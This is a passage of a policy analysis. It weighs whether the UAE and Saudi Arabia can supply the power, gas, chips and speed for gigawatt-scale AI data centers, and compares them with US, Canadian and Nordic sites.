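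Gas supplied 71% of the UAE's electricity in 2024, nuclear power 23% and renewables 5%, according to the EIA. All the nuclear power comes from Barakah, a 5.6 GW plant in Abu Dhabi whose fourth and last reactor began commercial operation in September 2024. The plant's output already goes to existing customers, so selling it to the campus would add no new power, as with the American contracts for reactors that are already running. Officials have discussed adding up to four more reactors, but a reactor that isn't yet under construction won't supply power by 2030.

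### What a 5 GW campus would use

If the campus drew 5 GW all year, it would use:

5 GW × 8,760 hours = 43.8 TWh

That is 25% of the UAE's demand in 2025, in line with the estimate of a quarter in Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The share depends on how busy the campus is and whether "5 GW" includes cooling:

| Assumption | Average draw | Yearly use | Share of 2025 demand |
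|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GW for the whole site, 70% used | 3.5 GW | 31 TWh | 18% |
| 5 GW for the whole site, always fully used | 5 GW | 44 TWh | 25% |
| 5 GW for computers alone, plus 30% for cooling and other overhead, always fully used | 6.5 GW | 57 TWh | 33% |

For comparison, a site drawing 5 GW all year would use about 1% of US electricity. The UAE would have to expand its whole power system for one customer. It has the money and authority to do this, but the work takes time. In May 2025, less than two weeks after the announcement, the UAE's energy minister, Suhail al-Mazrouei, said of data centers' demand, "It's overwhelming. I can tell you, even for a country like us." He was also worried about old grid equipment, according to Argus Media's *UAE warns of power crunch as data-demand soars* (2025).

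### The plants meant to supply it

The campus is to use nuclear, solar and gas power. These are the main sources that could serve it this decade:

| Source | Size | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Barakah nuclear plant | 5.6 GW | Already running |
| Masdar's solar and battery project | 5.2 GW of solar, 19 GWh of batteries | 2027 |
| New open-cycle gas turbines | 2.6 GW | 2027 |
| New combined-cycle gas turbines | 2.5 GW | 2028 |

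Masdar, a state-owned renewable energy company, broke ground on its project in October 2025. Alexander notes that Abu Dhabi first planned to use the electricity to make hydrogen and ammonia for export but will now use it mainly for data centers. The project will have 5.2 GW of panels but deliver at most 1 GW around the clock. During the day the panels serve customers and charge the batteries, which can then supply 1 GW for 19 hours, enough for the longest winter night. Supplying all 5 GW this way would take five such projects, with 26 GW of panels.

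The gas figures come from EWEC, the state company that buys Abu Dhabi's electricity. They probably include the 1 GW Al Dhafra plant, which belongs to the same investment program as the Masdar project. Zawya's *TAQA and EWEC announce financial closing* reports that the plant's owners have secured financing. EWEC wants the new turbines to help meet peak demand from 2027 onwards, so the campus will have to share them with other electricity users.

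The forecast of a 21.6 GW peak in 2029 dates from 2023, before anyone had announced the campus. Adding 5 GW gives 26.6 GW. If Abu Dhabi keeps all its present plants and opens the new ones on time, counting Masdar's project as 1 GW, it will have:

25 + 2.6 + 2.5 + 1 = 31.1 GW

That is 17% more than peak demand, slightly below the 20% reserve that PJM wants. The margin would be smaller after sunset, because some of the present 25 GW is solar. With only the first gigawatt of the campus running, the margin would be 38%. Abu Dhabi should therefore have no trouble powering 1 GW, but it would need more plants to power all 5 GW. One candidate is Taweelah C, a combined-cycle plant that EWEC may be planning, according to *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*, by Hundt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) at the law firm King & Spalding.

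The UAE had 6.8 GW of renewable capacity at the end of 2024 and expects its clean capacity, including nuclear, to pass 22 GW by 2031 (Rahman 2025, *UAE's clean energy capacity to exceed 22GW by 2031*). Most of the increase will probably be solar, which needs batteries to serve a campus at night.

An American company can't speed this up by contracting with a solar developer, as it would at home. Wood Mackenzie says that UAE rules don't allow such contracts and that only the government buys power from large solar farms. A company can generate its own power on or directly beside its site, but otherwise depends on the state's schedule. This is less of a problem for a campus the government wants than for an ordinary data center.

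### Where the gas would come from

Five gigawatts of data centers would need a billion cubic feet of gas a day, equal to 18% of what the UAE produced in 2025. The country wants to be able to do without imported gas by 2030 while also exporting more liquefied natural gas (LNG) and supplying its growing industries.

| New use of gas by 2030 | Billion cubic feet a day |
|---|---|
| Replacing imports from Qatar | 1.7 |
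| Ruwais LNG export plant, due in 2028 | 1.3 |
| Growth in other domestic demand | About 2.2 |
| 5 GW of data centers | 1.0 |
| Total | About 6.2 |

ADNOC Gas, the state-controlled company that supplies about 60% of the UAE's gas, expects domestic demand to rise 6% a year. The growth figure applies that rate from 2025. The National lists gas projects that would add 6.8 billion cubic feet a day, more than doubling the country's output. That would cover everything in the table, but only if every project opened by 2030. ADNOC, the parent company, only began seeking engineering bids for the Bab field in June 2026 and had not made a final decision on Diyab, an onshore field that is harder to develop.

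If Bab and Diyab were both delayed past 2030, the UAE would have 2.5 billion cubic feet a day less gas than planned. It could make up most of the difference by continuing to buy from Qatar under a contract that lasts until 2032. A gas shortage is therefore unlikely to stop the campus, though the UAE might have to give up its goal of self-sufficiency for a few years. After 2032, Qatari gas will cost more than under the present contract, which uses a price from 2003.

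### The campus so far

In May 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a groundbreaking for the first 1 GW of the campus. This first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a cluster the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI, with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. In October 2025, G42 said the first 200 MW would be ready in 2026 and the full gigawatt would take three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025).

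The first 200 MW is close to schedule. Workers began clearing land in June 2025, and satellite images from November showed two partly built data halls, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that both buildings are now complete and entering commissioning, when power, cooling and computers are tested before normal operation. If the tests go well, the first chips could be running around the end of 2026. Going from cleared land to finished buildings in about 18 months is fast.

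The same developer has been slower elsewhere. Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that its 100 MW data center in Ajman, another emirate, was due to open next, in December. That is more than a year late, according to Epoch AI.

On November 18, 2026, Epoch AI still expected the site to reach its full gigawatt in January 2028, which now looks too early. In Epoch AI's best case, eight more buildings start construction together in December 2025 and the site reaches 1 GW by the third quarter of 2027. The January 2028 estimate allows several more months because the buildings will probably start in stages. But in December 2026, G42 was only mobilizing workers and equipment for the next phase. Delaying Epoch AI's schedule by a year gives early 2029, a few months after G42's own target of October 2028.

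The other 4 GW has no published schedule. Forecasts of the UAE's total data center demand also imply that little of it will be running this decade. Wood Mackenzie expects that demand to grow from 3 TWh in 2025 to just over 6 TWh in 2030, when it would average about 0.7 GW. That is probably too low, because Stargate UAE alone could use more than 6 TWh a year at full size. Still, the forecast would be much higher if Wood Mackenzie expected several gigawatts of the campus to be running by 2030.

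Much of the power that does arrive may go to inference rather than training. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says Stargate UAE will be able to connect every government agency and company in the UAE to the most advanced models.

### Effects of the Iran war

Iranian attacks damaged gas facilities across the Gulf in 2026. In March, a drone strike set a large UAE gas field on fire, according to Bloomberg's *UAE Gas Field Struck, Key Oil Hub Halts as Attacks Intensify* (2026). Attacks also hit Habshan, the country's main gas-processing complex, which was running at 60% of capacity in May. Its operator then hoped to reach 80% by the end of the year and 100% in 2027, according to Dawn's *UAE's main gas complex to resume full capacity in 2027* (2026). By August, it had already restored 85% of capacity, according to Khan's *Adnoc Gas beats Q2 earning estimates but profits down on war disruption*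 (2026).

The UAE's domestic gas network stayed fully supplied in March, according to a person quoted in IntelliNews' *ADNOC restarts Habshan gas plant while LNG export disruptions continue*. The Habshan gas plant restarted, and pipeline gas kept coming from Qatar. The disruption in the Strait of Hormuz mainly affected LNG exports, and gas the UAE can't export is available for its own power plants. So the war has not yet caused a lasting shortage of fuel for electricity. But the UAE relied partly on gas from Qatar, which Iran was also attacking, and both of the UAE's LNG import terminals are inside the strait.

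Shipping problems could delay equipment more than fuel. Developers can fly in chips, but turbines and large transformers normally come by sea. Ships can unload outside the Strait of Hormuz, at Fujairah in the UAE or Sohar in Oman, and trucks or trains can take the cargo from there. But this overland route is slower and harder for a machine weighing hundreds of tonnes.

The biggest change is to the campus. In September 2026, six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans because of the Iranian attacks (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centers around the country instead of one 10-square-mile campus. The first gigawatt is to continue at the original site, with changes to protect it from drones and missiles. G42 said work on it was going as planned.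 Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect cost or timing.

Officials are considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling, all of which would add construction time. Several smaller sites would also each need their own substations and transmission lines, though some could go next to power plants with spare transmission capacity. The remaining 4 GW will therefore probably take longer to build than it would have on one campus.

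Splitting the campus would also eliminate Abu Dhabi's main advantage over other places, which is having several gigawatts on a single site. A developer could still link the UAE's sites by fiber for a large training run, but it could do the same with sites in Texas and New Mexico.

### Chips, equipment and heat

The UAE can't fill its data centers without US export licenses for the chips. The United States approved a first set of exports in November 2025, and the first batch had arrived by about May 2026, according to Wccftech's technology news report *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. Epoch AI says reported agreements suggest G42 or Oracle can acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year for Stargate UAE.

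At Abilene, each chip accounts for about 2.1 kilowatts of computer power. At that rate, the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi needs about 95,000 chips, nearly a year's allowance, and the full gigawatt needs about 480,000, or almost five years' worth. Newer chips draw more power, so a building needs fewer of them. If they drew twice as much, the remaining 800 MW would take about two years. The campus's other 4 GW would then take nearly ten more, unless Washington raised the allowance or gave other American companies on the campus their own licenses. Washington can change the allowance much faster than anyone can build a power plant, but for now the allowance could delay the later phases even if the electricity arrived early.

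The Gulf also buys turbines from the same few makers as the United States, and war repairs have increased the competition for them. *$25 Billion in Middle East War Damage To Disrupt Energy Supply Chains* (2026), an article in the petroleum engineering journal JPT, reports that Qatar lost two of its LNG production units and that full recovery could take up to five years because only three companies supply the large turbines they need. The UAE's plants due in 2027 and 2028 should not be delayed if EWEC has already secured their turbines. Any further large gas plants for the rest of the campus would join a queue that runs past 2030. Solar panels and batteries don't need turbines, which may be one reason Abu Dhabi is relying on them so heavily.

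Heat increases the power needed to cool each chip. Data centers in the region use about 1.8 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers, compared with a world average of 1.54, according to Alexander. For 1 GW of computers, that is an extra 260 MW. These averages include many older buildings, and new AI sites with liquid cooling should use much less extra electricity. But temperatures in the UAE can pass 45°C, and data center cooling needs the most power on summer afternoons, when other demand for air conditioning also peaks.

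### HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has the Gulf's largest power system. It generated more than half of the six Gulf states' total of about 756 TWh in 2023, while the UAE generated less than a quarter. Saudi peak demand has grown by more than 60% since 2010, mainly because of industry and cooling, according to The National (2026). As in the UAE, the grid has much more spare capacity in winter than in summer.

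The kingdom is adding solar, wind and batteries quickly. It connected 7.8 GWh of batteries at three sites in December 2025 and wants about 48 GWh by 2030, according to Hundt and colleagues. That would be enough to run 2 GW of data centers for a day, though the batteries will serve the whole grid. The country also still has to build the plants that charge them.

HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, aims for 1.9 GW of data centers by 2030 and 6.6 GW within about a decade. It is partnering with xAI on 500 MW and with Cisco and the chipmaker AMD on up to 1 GW by 2030. In February 2025, the government also announced a 1.5 GW data center in Neom, a new city in the northwest, to run on renewable power. In September 2026, HUMAIN said its plans for more than 6 GW were on schedule despite the war, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), in the Saudi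 business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah.

HUMAIN has much less to show for its plans than Abu Dhabi does, and most of its announcements are about partnerships and money. In January 2026 it secured $1.2 billion for its first 250 MW, and by September it was trying to raise another $2.5 billion. In November it signed financing deals worth $667 million, according to a headline in TradeArabia's *ADNOC Gas reports $1.34 bn Q3 net income, doubles quarterly profit* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Stargate UAE will cost $37.9 billion for 1 GW, including chips. At that price, HUMAIN's first 250 MW would cost about $9.5 billion and its 2030 target about $72 billion. Its partners and the Saudi state could provide the rest of the money, but they would have to spend it within four years.

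If HUMAIN met its 2030 target and the UAE finished Stargate UAE plus another gigawatt, the main AI projects in Saudi Arabia and the UAE would have about 4 GW by the end of 2030. That might be enough for one large training run at the low end of the 4 to 6 GW range, if a single developer could use all of it across both countries and no chips were kept for other work.

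## How US sites compare with foreign ones in speed and value

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data center could open about two months sooner in the UAE than in the United States. Their June 2026 financial model also gives the UAE its 3.5% advantage in value. This is the most careful case for the Gulf's speed, but it describes a 100 MW site. Frontier training needs gigawatt-scale sites, and developers have already built two of those in the United States faster than Abu Dhabi's developer plans to build its own.

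### How the Carnegie model works

Phillips-Robins and colleagues imagined the same data center, filled with Nvidia GB200 chips, in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each country they estimated how long the site would take to open, what it would cost to build and run, and how much tax it would pay. They assumed the same revenue everywhere, with each chip initially renting for $10 an hour and in use 70% of the time. They also assumed that the owner would replace the chips every four years.

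They then combined twelve years of income and spending into one figure, the life-cycle value. Money that arrives later is worth less today, so they discounted future cash by about 6% a year. They also added what the site would be worth at the end, which they put at eight times its average yearly profit before interest, taxes and depreciation. In simplified form:

life-cycle value = sum over 12 years of (revenue − costs − taxes) ÷ 1.06^year + (8 × average yearly profit) ÷ 1.06^12

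For the American site, this comes to roughly $10 billion.

### Why a delay costs more than expensive power

The table gives the effect of various changes on the American site, from Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

| Change | Loss in life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
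| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of one like Finland's | $60 million |

Most of the cost of a delay comes from discounting. At 6% a year, $100 that arrives a year late is worth $100 ÷ 1.06 = $94.34 today. If the whole project moves back a year, its value shrinks in the same proportion:

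$10 billion ÷ 1.06 = $9.43 billion

That is a loss of about $570 million, close to the model's $543 million.

Electricity is a small cost by comparison. A site drawing 100 MW all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, which costs about $66 million at the 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour that Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume. The site earns nearly $200 million a month when its chips are new, so doubling the power price would cost it about ten days of that revenue a year. Even free electricity would add only about $441 million to the site's value, less than a one-year delay would subtract. Cheap Gulf power is therefore a weak reason to move unless it is also available sooner.

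The $543 million may understate what a delay costs a frontier developer. In that estimate, the income and the chip purchase are only postponed, but a developer whose model comes out a year late may lose customers for good. Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention this advantage of being early, but they probably left it out of their figure, since discounting explains nearly all of the $543 million.

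Their revenue estimate of nearly $200 million a month for 100 MW looks high. It equals about $24 billion a year per gigawatt, twice what Thomas of Cleanview estimates. They started from the hourly price at the cloud company CoreWeave, and large customers with long contracts usually pay less. In their model, 5% more revenue raises the site's value by 8.5%. If the same ratio applies to decreases, 11% less revenue would lower the value by about 19%, and doubling the power price would then reduce it as much as a year's delay would. So delay matters more than power prices only while AI computing remains very profitable.

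### A two-month lead

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that time to power is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. They estimate two to three years for most of the other countries.

Each figure is the average time for two ways of powering the site. In the United States, a developer who installs gas generators as bridge power needs about 18 months, while one who waits for the grid needs about 30. A company in a hurry would choose the generators and beat the UAE's average by four months, but on-site power may be quicker than the average in the UAE too.

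The American estimate also involves a lot of judgment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues began with Epoch AI's records of 20 US sites, which averaged 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with grid power. They added five months to each average because grid queues have grown and Epoch AI may track unusually fast projects. Those are good reasons, but without the adjustment the overall American average would be 19 months instead of 24, which is shorter than the UAE's 22. The researchers also have only moderate-to-low confidence in their estimates for other countries. The two-month difference is therefore too small to show which country is faster.

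Speed explains only part of the UAE's 3.5% advantage. On a $10 billion site, 3.5% is $350 million, about what a six-month delay costs. A two-month delay should cost about $120 million, judging by the figure for a three-month delay. The rest presumably comes from differences in taxes and costs. Some of it could also be an artifact of the model, which discounts whole years at a time and so makes the effect of short delays uneven.

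Changing opening dates by a year or less can alter the rankings. If American projects opened nine months sooner, the United States would be first, while a year's delay would drop it to fifth. India would rise from fifth to second if its projects opened a year sooner.

### The cost of the Iran war

The UAE's lead disappears in both of Carnegie's war scenarios:

| | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
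| Construction delay | 6 months | 12 months |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding computers | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance, per year | 0.5% of the cost of the site | 1% of the cost of the site |
| UAE's value compared with the United States | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

The prolonged war would also put the UAE behind Finland and Canada.

Insurance could be a bigger problem than either scenario assumes. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs about $3.8 billion per 100 MW, so a 1% premium would be $38 million a year, more than half of the American site's electricity bill. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf jumped to 5% of the amount covered after the fighting began. Owners may insure only part of a site, and prices may have fallen since. But if a company had to insure everything at close to that price, the UAE would be a much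 worse investment than the prolonged-war scenario suggests.

The first buildings in Abu Dhabi were finished close to schedule, so the war doesn't seem to have delayed them by six months. The later phases, which may move to other sites, are at greater risk.

### What the model leaves out

A 100 MW site is about a sixtieth of the size needed for a 6 GW training run, so results for 100 MW sites may not apply to larger ones. On-site gas gives American developers much of their speed, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it will be hard to use for sites of several gigawatts, because contractors have little experience with plants that large and reliability is harder to ensure. The UAE would also struggle at that scale, since it would need new power plants for most of its planned campus.

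The American estimate also assumes a state that welcomes data centers, such as Texas rather than California. That is reasonable for training, because a developer can choose the state, but it could become less so if the welcoming states start restricting data centers. Legislators in Georgia and Oklahoma, which have few restrictions now, have proposed bills to block new ones.

The model leaves out the time spent before approval on choosing a site, early planning and land permits, because companies rarely publish those dates. This may be its most important omission, and it probably favors the United States. Officials in Abu Dhabi can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, while an American developer has to deal with a county, a utility and several regulators. If this stage took six months longer in the United States, the UAE's lead would grow from two months to eight, and the American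 site would lose roughly another 3.5% of its value.

### How long the largest sites have taken

Construction records give a better idea of what happens above 100 MW. Epoch AI measures construction time from the first visible land clearing or construction. If it has no direct evidence that a building is running, it usually assumes operation begins 150 days after the roof is finished. The table counts only the power for computers. Epoch AI reports that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

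| Site | Running now | Planned | Months from ground-breaking to first operation | Main power source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (xAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW, 2027 | 8 | Gas turbines in nearby Mississippi |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW, 2028 | 16 | Grid, with backup generators |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 824 MW | 16 | On-site gas and grid |
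| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | 676 MW | 1,022 MW, 2028 | 41 | On-site gas for the newer buildings |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 636 MW | 30 | Not given |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 369 MW | 2,263 MW, 2028 | 33 | Grid |
| Frontier, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 0 | 1,400 MW, 2028 | 24, expected | On-site gas engines |
| Jupiter, New Mexico (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 0 | 1,750 MW, 2028 | 39, expected | On-site fuel cells |
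| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | 0 | 2,064 MW, 2029 | 48, expected | New gas plants nearby |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi (G42, for OpenAI) | 0 | 1,000 MW, 2028 or 2029 | 19, expected | State utility |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 473 MW | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| CoreWeave Norway | 42 MW | 42 MW | 18 | Not given |
| xAI and HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | None reported | 500 MW | Not given | Not given |

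Abu Dhabi is building Stargate UAE quickly, but American developers can match its speed. Epoch AI dates the site's land clearing to June 2025. If the first chips start running at the end of 2026, the project will have taken 19 months to reach that point, faster than three of the six American sites already running and slower than the other three. Another Amazon site, now at 284 MW, took about 21 months, according to Epoch AI.

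Abu Dhabi looks slower than two US sites at reaching 1,000 MW of computers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the start of xAI's site to February 2025, and the site had passed 1,000 MW within about 21 months. New Carlisle took about 32 months, based on the dates in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. G42's target for reaching 1,000 MW at Stargate UAE, the Abu Dhabi site, is October 2028, 40 months after work began.

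Few companies could copy xAI, which expanded next to an existing building and used trailer-mounted turbines that are now the subject of a lawsuit over air permits. New Carlisle is a fairer comparison, and it still reached 1,000 MW eight months faster than Stargate UAE will if G42 meets its target. That doesn't show that the same developer would have been slower in the Gulf, since G42 may be adding buildings gradually to match the limited number of American chips it can import each year.

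Small differences in how sources measure build time can easily hide a two-month gap. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) counts from September 2024 at New Carlisle and reports seven buildings running within seven months. Epoch AI counts from February 2024 and gets 16 months for the same buildings. For Abilene, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 16 months until the first building was fully working, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues also give 13 months, which is about when Oracle delivered the first chips.

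The 41-month figure for Prometheus is also misleading. The campus began in 2022 as ordinary data centers, and most of the new capacity is in weatherproof tents that Meta put up much faster.

### Finished buildings without power

Meta's sites are the best evidence that power delays American projects. At Prometheus, Meta had largely finished 12 tents on the northern part of the campus by the end of August 2026, but none had its main power supply. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimates that six of them began operating around the end of November, when a new gas plant was due. The other six may have to wait for another plant until July 2028, almost two years after the tents were largely finished. Epoch AI calls that date conservative.

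The wait could be even longer in Louisiana. Three buildings at Meta's Hyperion campus were complete by September 2026, and their cooling equipment was nearly installed. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects that the campus will start operating at the end of 2028, when the utility, Entergy, is due to finish two gas plants with a combined capacity of 1,508 MW. Some buildings could open sooner if Entergy can supply them from its existing plants, but otherwise they will stand idle for more than two years.

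Going to Abu Dhabi would probably not have avoided these delays. The first gigawatt there is due between late 2028 and early 2029, about the same time as the first 1,117 MW at Meta's Hyperion site. Meta started about six months earlier, so building in Abu Dhabi would have been somewhat faster if G42 keeps to its schedule. A company choosing a site today might do better in another American state than in either place.

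Power isn't the only cause of delay. Developers planned to finish Abilene's third and fourth buildings in March 2026, but neither was online in June, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Epoch AI had estimated that both started operating in May. By September, Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings. The delay was a matter of months. Anthropic passed 1 GW of total site power at New Carlisle before OpenAI did at Abilene.

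### Where companies have gone for more power

SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Microsoft spread its Fairwater data centers across the United States to get enough electricity, and that the Atlanta and Wisconsin sites are about 700 miles apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network that lets the two sites train models together.

Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta now have about 1 GW of computers between them. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* and *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* put their combined planned capacity at about 2.9 GW. Both sites probably provide training for OpenAI. They are the clearest example of a company that needed more power than one place could offer and found it within the US. They also make training across distant sites look less experimental, though Microsoft hasn't shown it can train a single model on all of their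 combined capacity.

OpenAI's largest planned additions, Frontier and Jupiter, are also in the United States, and each is bigger than Stargate UAE. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, Frontier's first building should open in August 2027 and the whole campus should reach 1,400 MW by late 2028. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, the whole Jupiter site should reach 1,750 MW by the end of 2028, though some of it could start sooner.

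OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene, and Lordstown, an Ohio town where it has a site, banned future data centers, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*. But in April 2026 OpenAI still had seven US sites in progress, including Abilene.

There is little sign so far that large clusters are leaving the United States. The country had about three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing in May 2025, compared with 14% in China and less than 5% in the European Union. The five largest sites that Epoch AI tracks are all American. Nusajaya, in Malaysia, was fifth until Epoch AI updated its estimates for Prometheus.

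Ordinary cloud computing shows a similar pattern. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026) places 15 of the 20 largest locations for the biggest cloud companies' data centers in the United States. The number abroad fell from seven to five in two years.

These records are imperfect evidence about the future. Epoch AI covers the United States more thoroughly than other countries, though a 1 GW site abroad would be hard to miss. The sites running today also reflect decisions made from 2022 to 2025, before some of the worst power shortages. If companies began moving training abroad this year, the new sites might not appear in these rankings until 2028.

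### American companies in Saudi Arabia

xAI is one of the few frontier developers to say that it could build faster in the Gulf. When it announced a 500 MW project with HUMAIN, its head, Elon Musk, said that the Saudi company would help "build that future faster in Saudi Arabia", according to Baxtel, a data center directory. The companies had not named a location. Parvathy S, in *HUMAIN & xAI Partner to Develop Data Center in Saudi Arabia*, describes the November 2025 deal as a framework agreement, which is an early stage.

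xAI's own record is a reason to doubt that speed was the main attraction. A month before the announcement, it had started the first 239 MW of Colossus 2 after about eight months of work, and the site has since grown to five times that size. No Saudi project has come close to that pace. The deal also included making xAI's chatbot, Grok, available across Saudi Arabia, which is inference. The Saudi site could also train models, but 500 MW would be small for a frontier run by the time it opened.

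Together AI, an American cloud company, made a 250 MW agreement with HUMAIN in 2026. Together AI rents out computing and runs openly available models for its customers. Some customers train models, but Together AI doesn't compete to build the most capable ones. The 250 MW is about 4% of what a 6 GW training run would need. The agreement is evidence that American companies want computing in Saudi Arabia, but not that frontier training has to go there.

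HUMAIN wants to handle about 6% of the world's AI workload, according to S&P Global. That would make it an important provider of AI computing, but American developers could do without it if their US sites opened on time.

### Canada and the Nordic countries

If a company had to leave the United States, Canada and Finland would be serious alternatives to the Gulf. Both rank just behind the United States in Carnegie's model. Canada has a lot of hydroelectric power, and cold weather in both countries reduces the electricity needed for cooling. They also avoid the risk of Iranian attacks, which is enough to put both ahead of the UAE if the war is prolonged.

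Much of Finland's speed comes from policy. Developers there can pursue several permits at once, and Finland built its power system around large wind farms that often produce more than the country needs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that Finland still has transmission bottlenecks. Denmark, Norway and Sweden have also offered some mix of lower energy taxes, faster permits and investment in the grid.

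These countries lack experience with very large AI sites. CoreWeave's 42 MW building in southern Norway opened about 18 months after construction began, according to dates in Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data. That is as fast as Abu Dhabi, but a 6 GW training run would need more than 140 buildings of that size. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined have less computing power than New Carlisle.

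Abu Dhabi is therefore further along than Canada or the Nordic countries in building a gigawatt site, which is a good reason for a developer to consider it. But a company that needed only a few hundred megawatts abroad could link its American sites to one in Canada or Finland, which would need a shorter cable and much less war insurance than one in Abu Dhabi.

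## Which limit binds through 2030

The fifth premise of the necessity claim is that power, rather than chips or money, is the binding constraint on AI computing. For 2026 and 2027 that is at best half true, because chips and memory are about as scarce as power, and a site with plenty of electricity is no use to a developer without chips. From 2028, US power could become the tightest limit, but only if companies keep raising their AI spending by roughly 50% a year.

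### How to tell which input is scarce

Suppose a developer owns 400,000 chips that need 3 kilowatts each but has only 900 MW of power, enough to run 300,000 of them. Power is its binding constraint, because another 300 MW would let it run the rest, while additional chips would sit unused. If it had 1,500 MW instead, chips would be the binding constraint, and 300 MW would go unused until more chips arrived.

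A country can have one company short of power and another short of chips, in which case more of either would raise the country's total computing capacity somewhat.

Chips in storage are a sign that power or finished buildings are scarce, while empty halls with power are a sign of a chip shortage. High prices for on-site generators are harder to interpret and don't prove that power is scarcer than chips. The generators cost roughly $1.4–2.9 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $38 billion for the whole data center. Since a gigawatt of AI computing earns $10–12 billion a year, a company would pay for generators even to open a few months sooner.

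Chip prices may understate the shortage. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, reported in its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that its gross margin rose from about 56% in 2024 to 62% in the last quarter of 2025. But its finance chief also said that pricing would stay "strategic, not opportunistic". If TSMC charges less than its most desperate customers would pay, the shortage will show up mainly as longer waits for chips rather than higher prices.

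The Gulf argument also depends on whether a shortage is American or worldwide. A slow county permit or a missing transmission line is a reason to build elsewhere, but a developer short of chips, memory or transformers would have the same problem in Abu Dhabi.

### Microsoft's unused chips and TSMC's full factories

In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast with Sam Altman that the company's problem was power, not chip supply. "I don't have warm shells to plug into," he said, according to TechRadar. A warm shell is an empty data center with power, water and other services ready, so part of the problem may have been construction. The best-known remark from the interview was about chips in inventory that Microsoft couldn't plug in. In the longer quotation in Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, he first describes this as a hypothetical problem for companies that can't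 build fast enough close to power, then calls it "my problem today".

CSIS had similarly written in March 2025 that the big cloud companies couldn't get enough electricity for the chips they already had, and that even access to high-end chips was therefore a secondary concern.

In 2026, TSMC described a shortage of chipmaking capacity. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January that cloud companies, which are usually its customers' customers, were asking TSMC directly for capacity. In June, he told shareholders, "It will be a long time before we can meet customer demand" (Quartz, 2026). Wei has an interest in advertising strong demand, but much less in admitting that TSMC can't meet it. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply.

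Microsoft and TSMC could both be right. TSMC's customers now plan with it at least two to three years ahead, so a company can easily receive chips before a delayed building is ready. For the same reason, a cloud company that asked TSMC in 2026 for more capacity was mostly planning for 2028 or later, and presumably expects to have power by then. Some may be asking for more than they need, as data center developers do when they file the same grid request in several places, but a company that expected a power shortage to stop it in 2028 would have little reason to press for more chips.

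### Chips, packaging and memory

TSMC is expanding quickly. Its capital spending rose from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025, and it budgeted $52–56 billion for 2026. It expects revenue from AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, to grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage a year from 2024 to 2029.

Most of the new factories will not help before 2028. TSMC has finished the building for its second Arizona factory, but it doesn't expect high-volume production there until the second half of 2027. In the meantime, it is increasing output at its existing factories, partly by converting production lines from older chips to newer ones.

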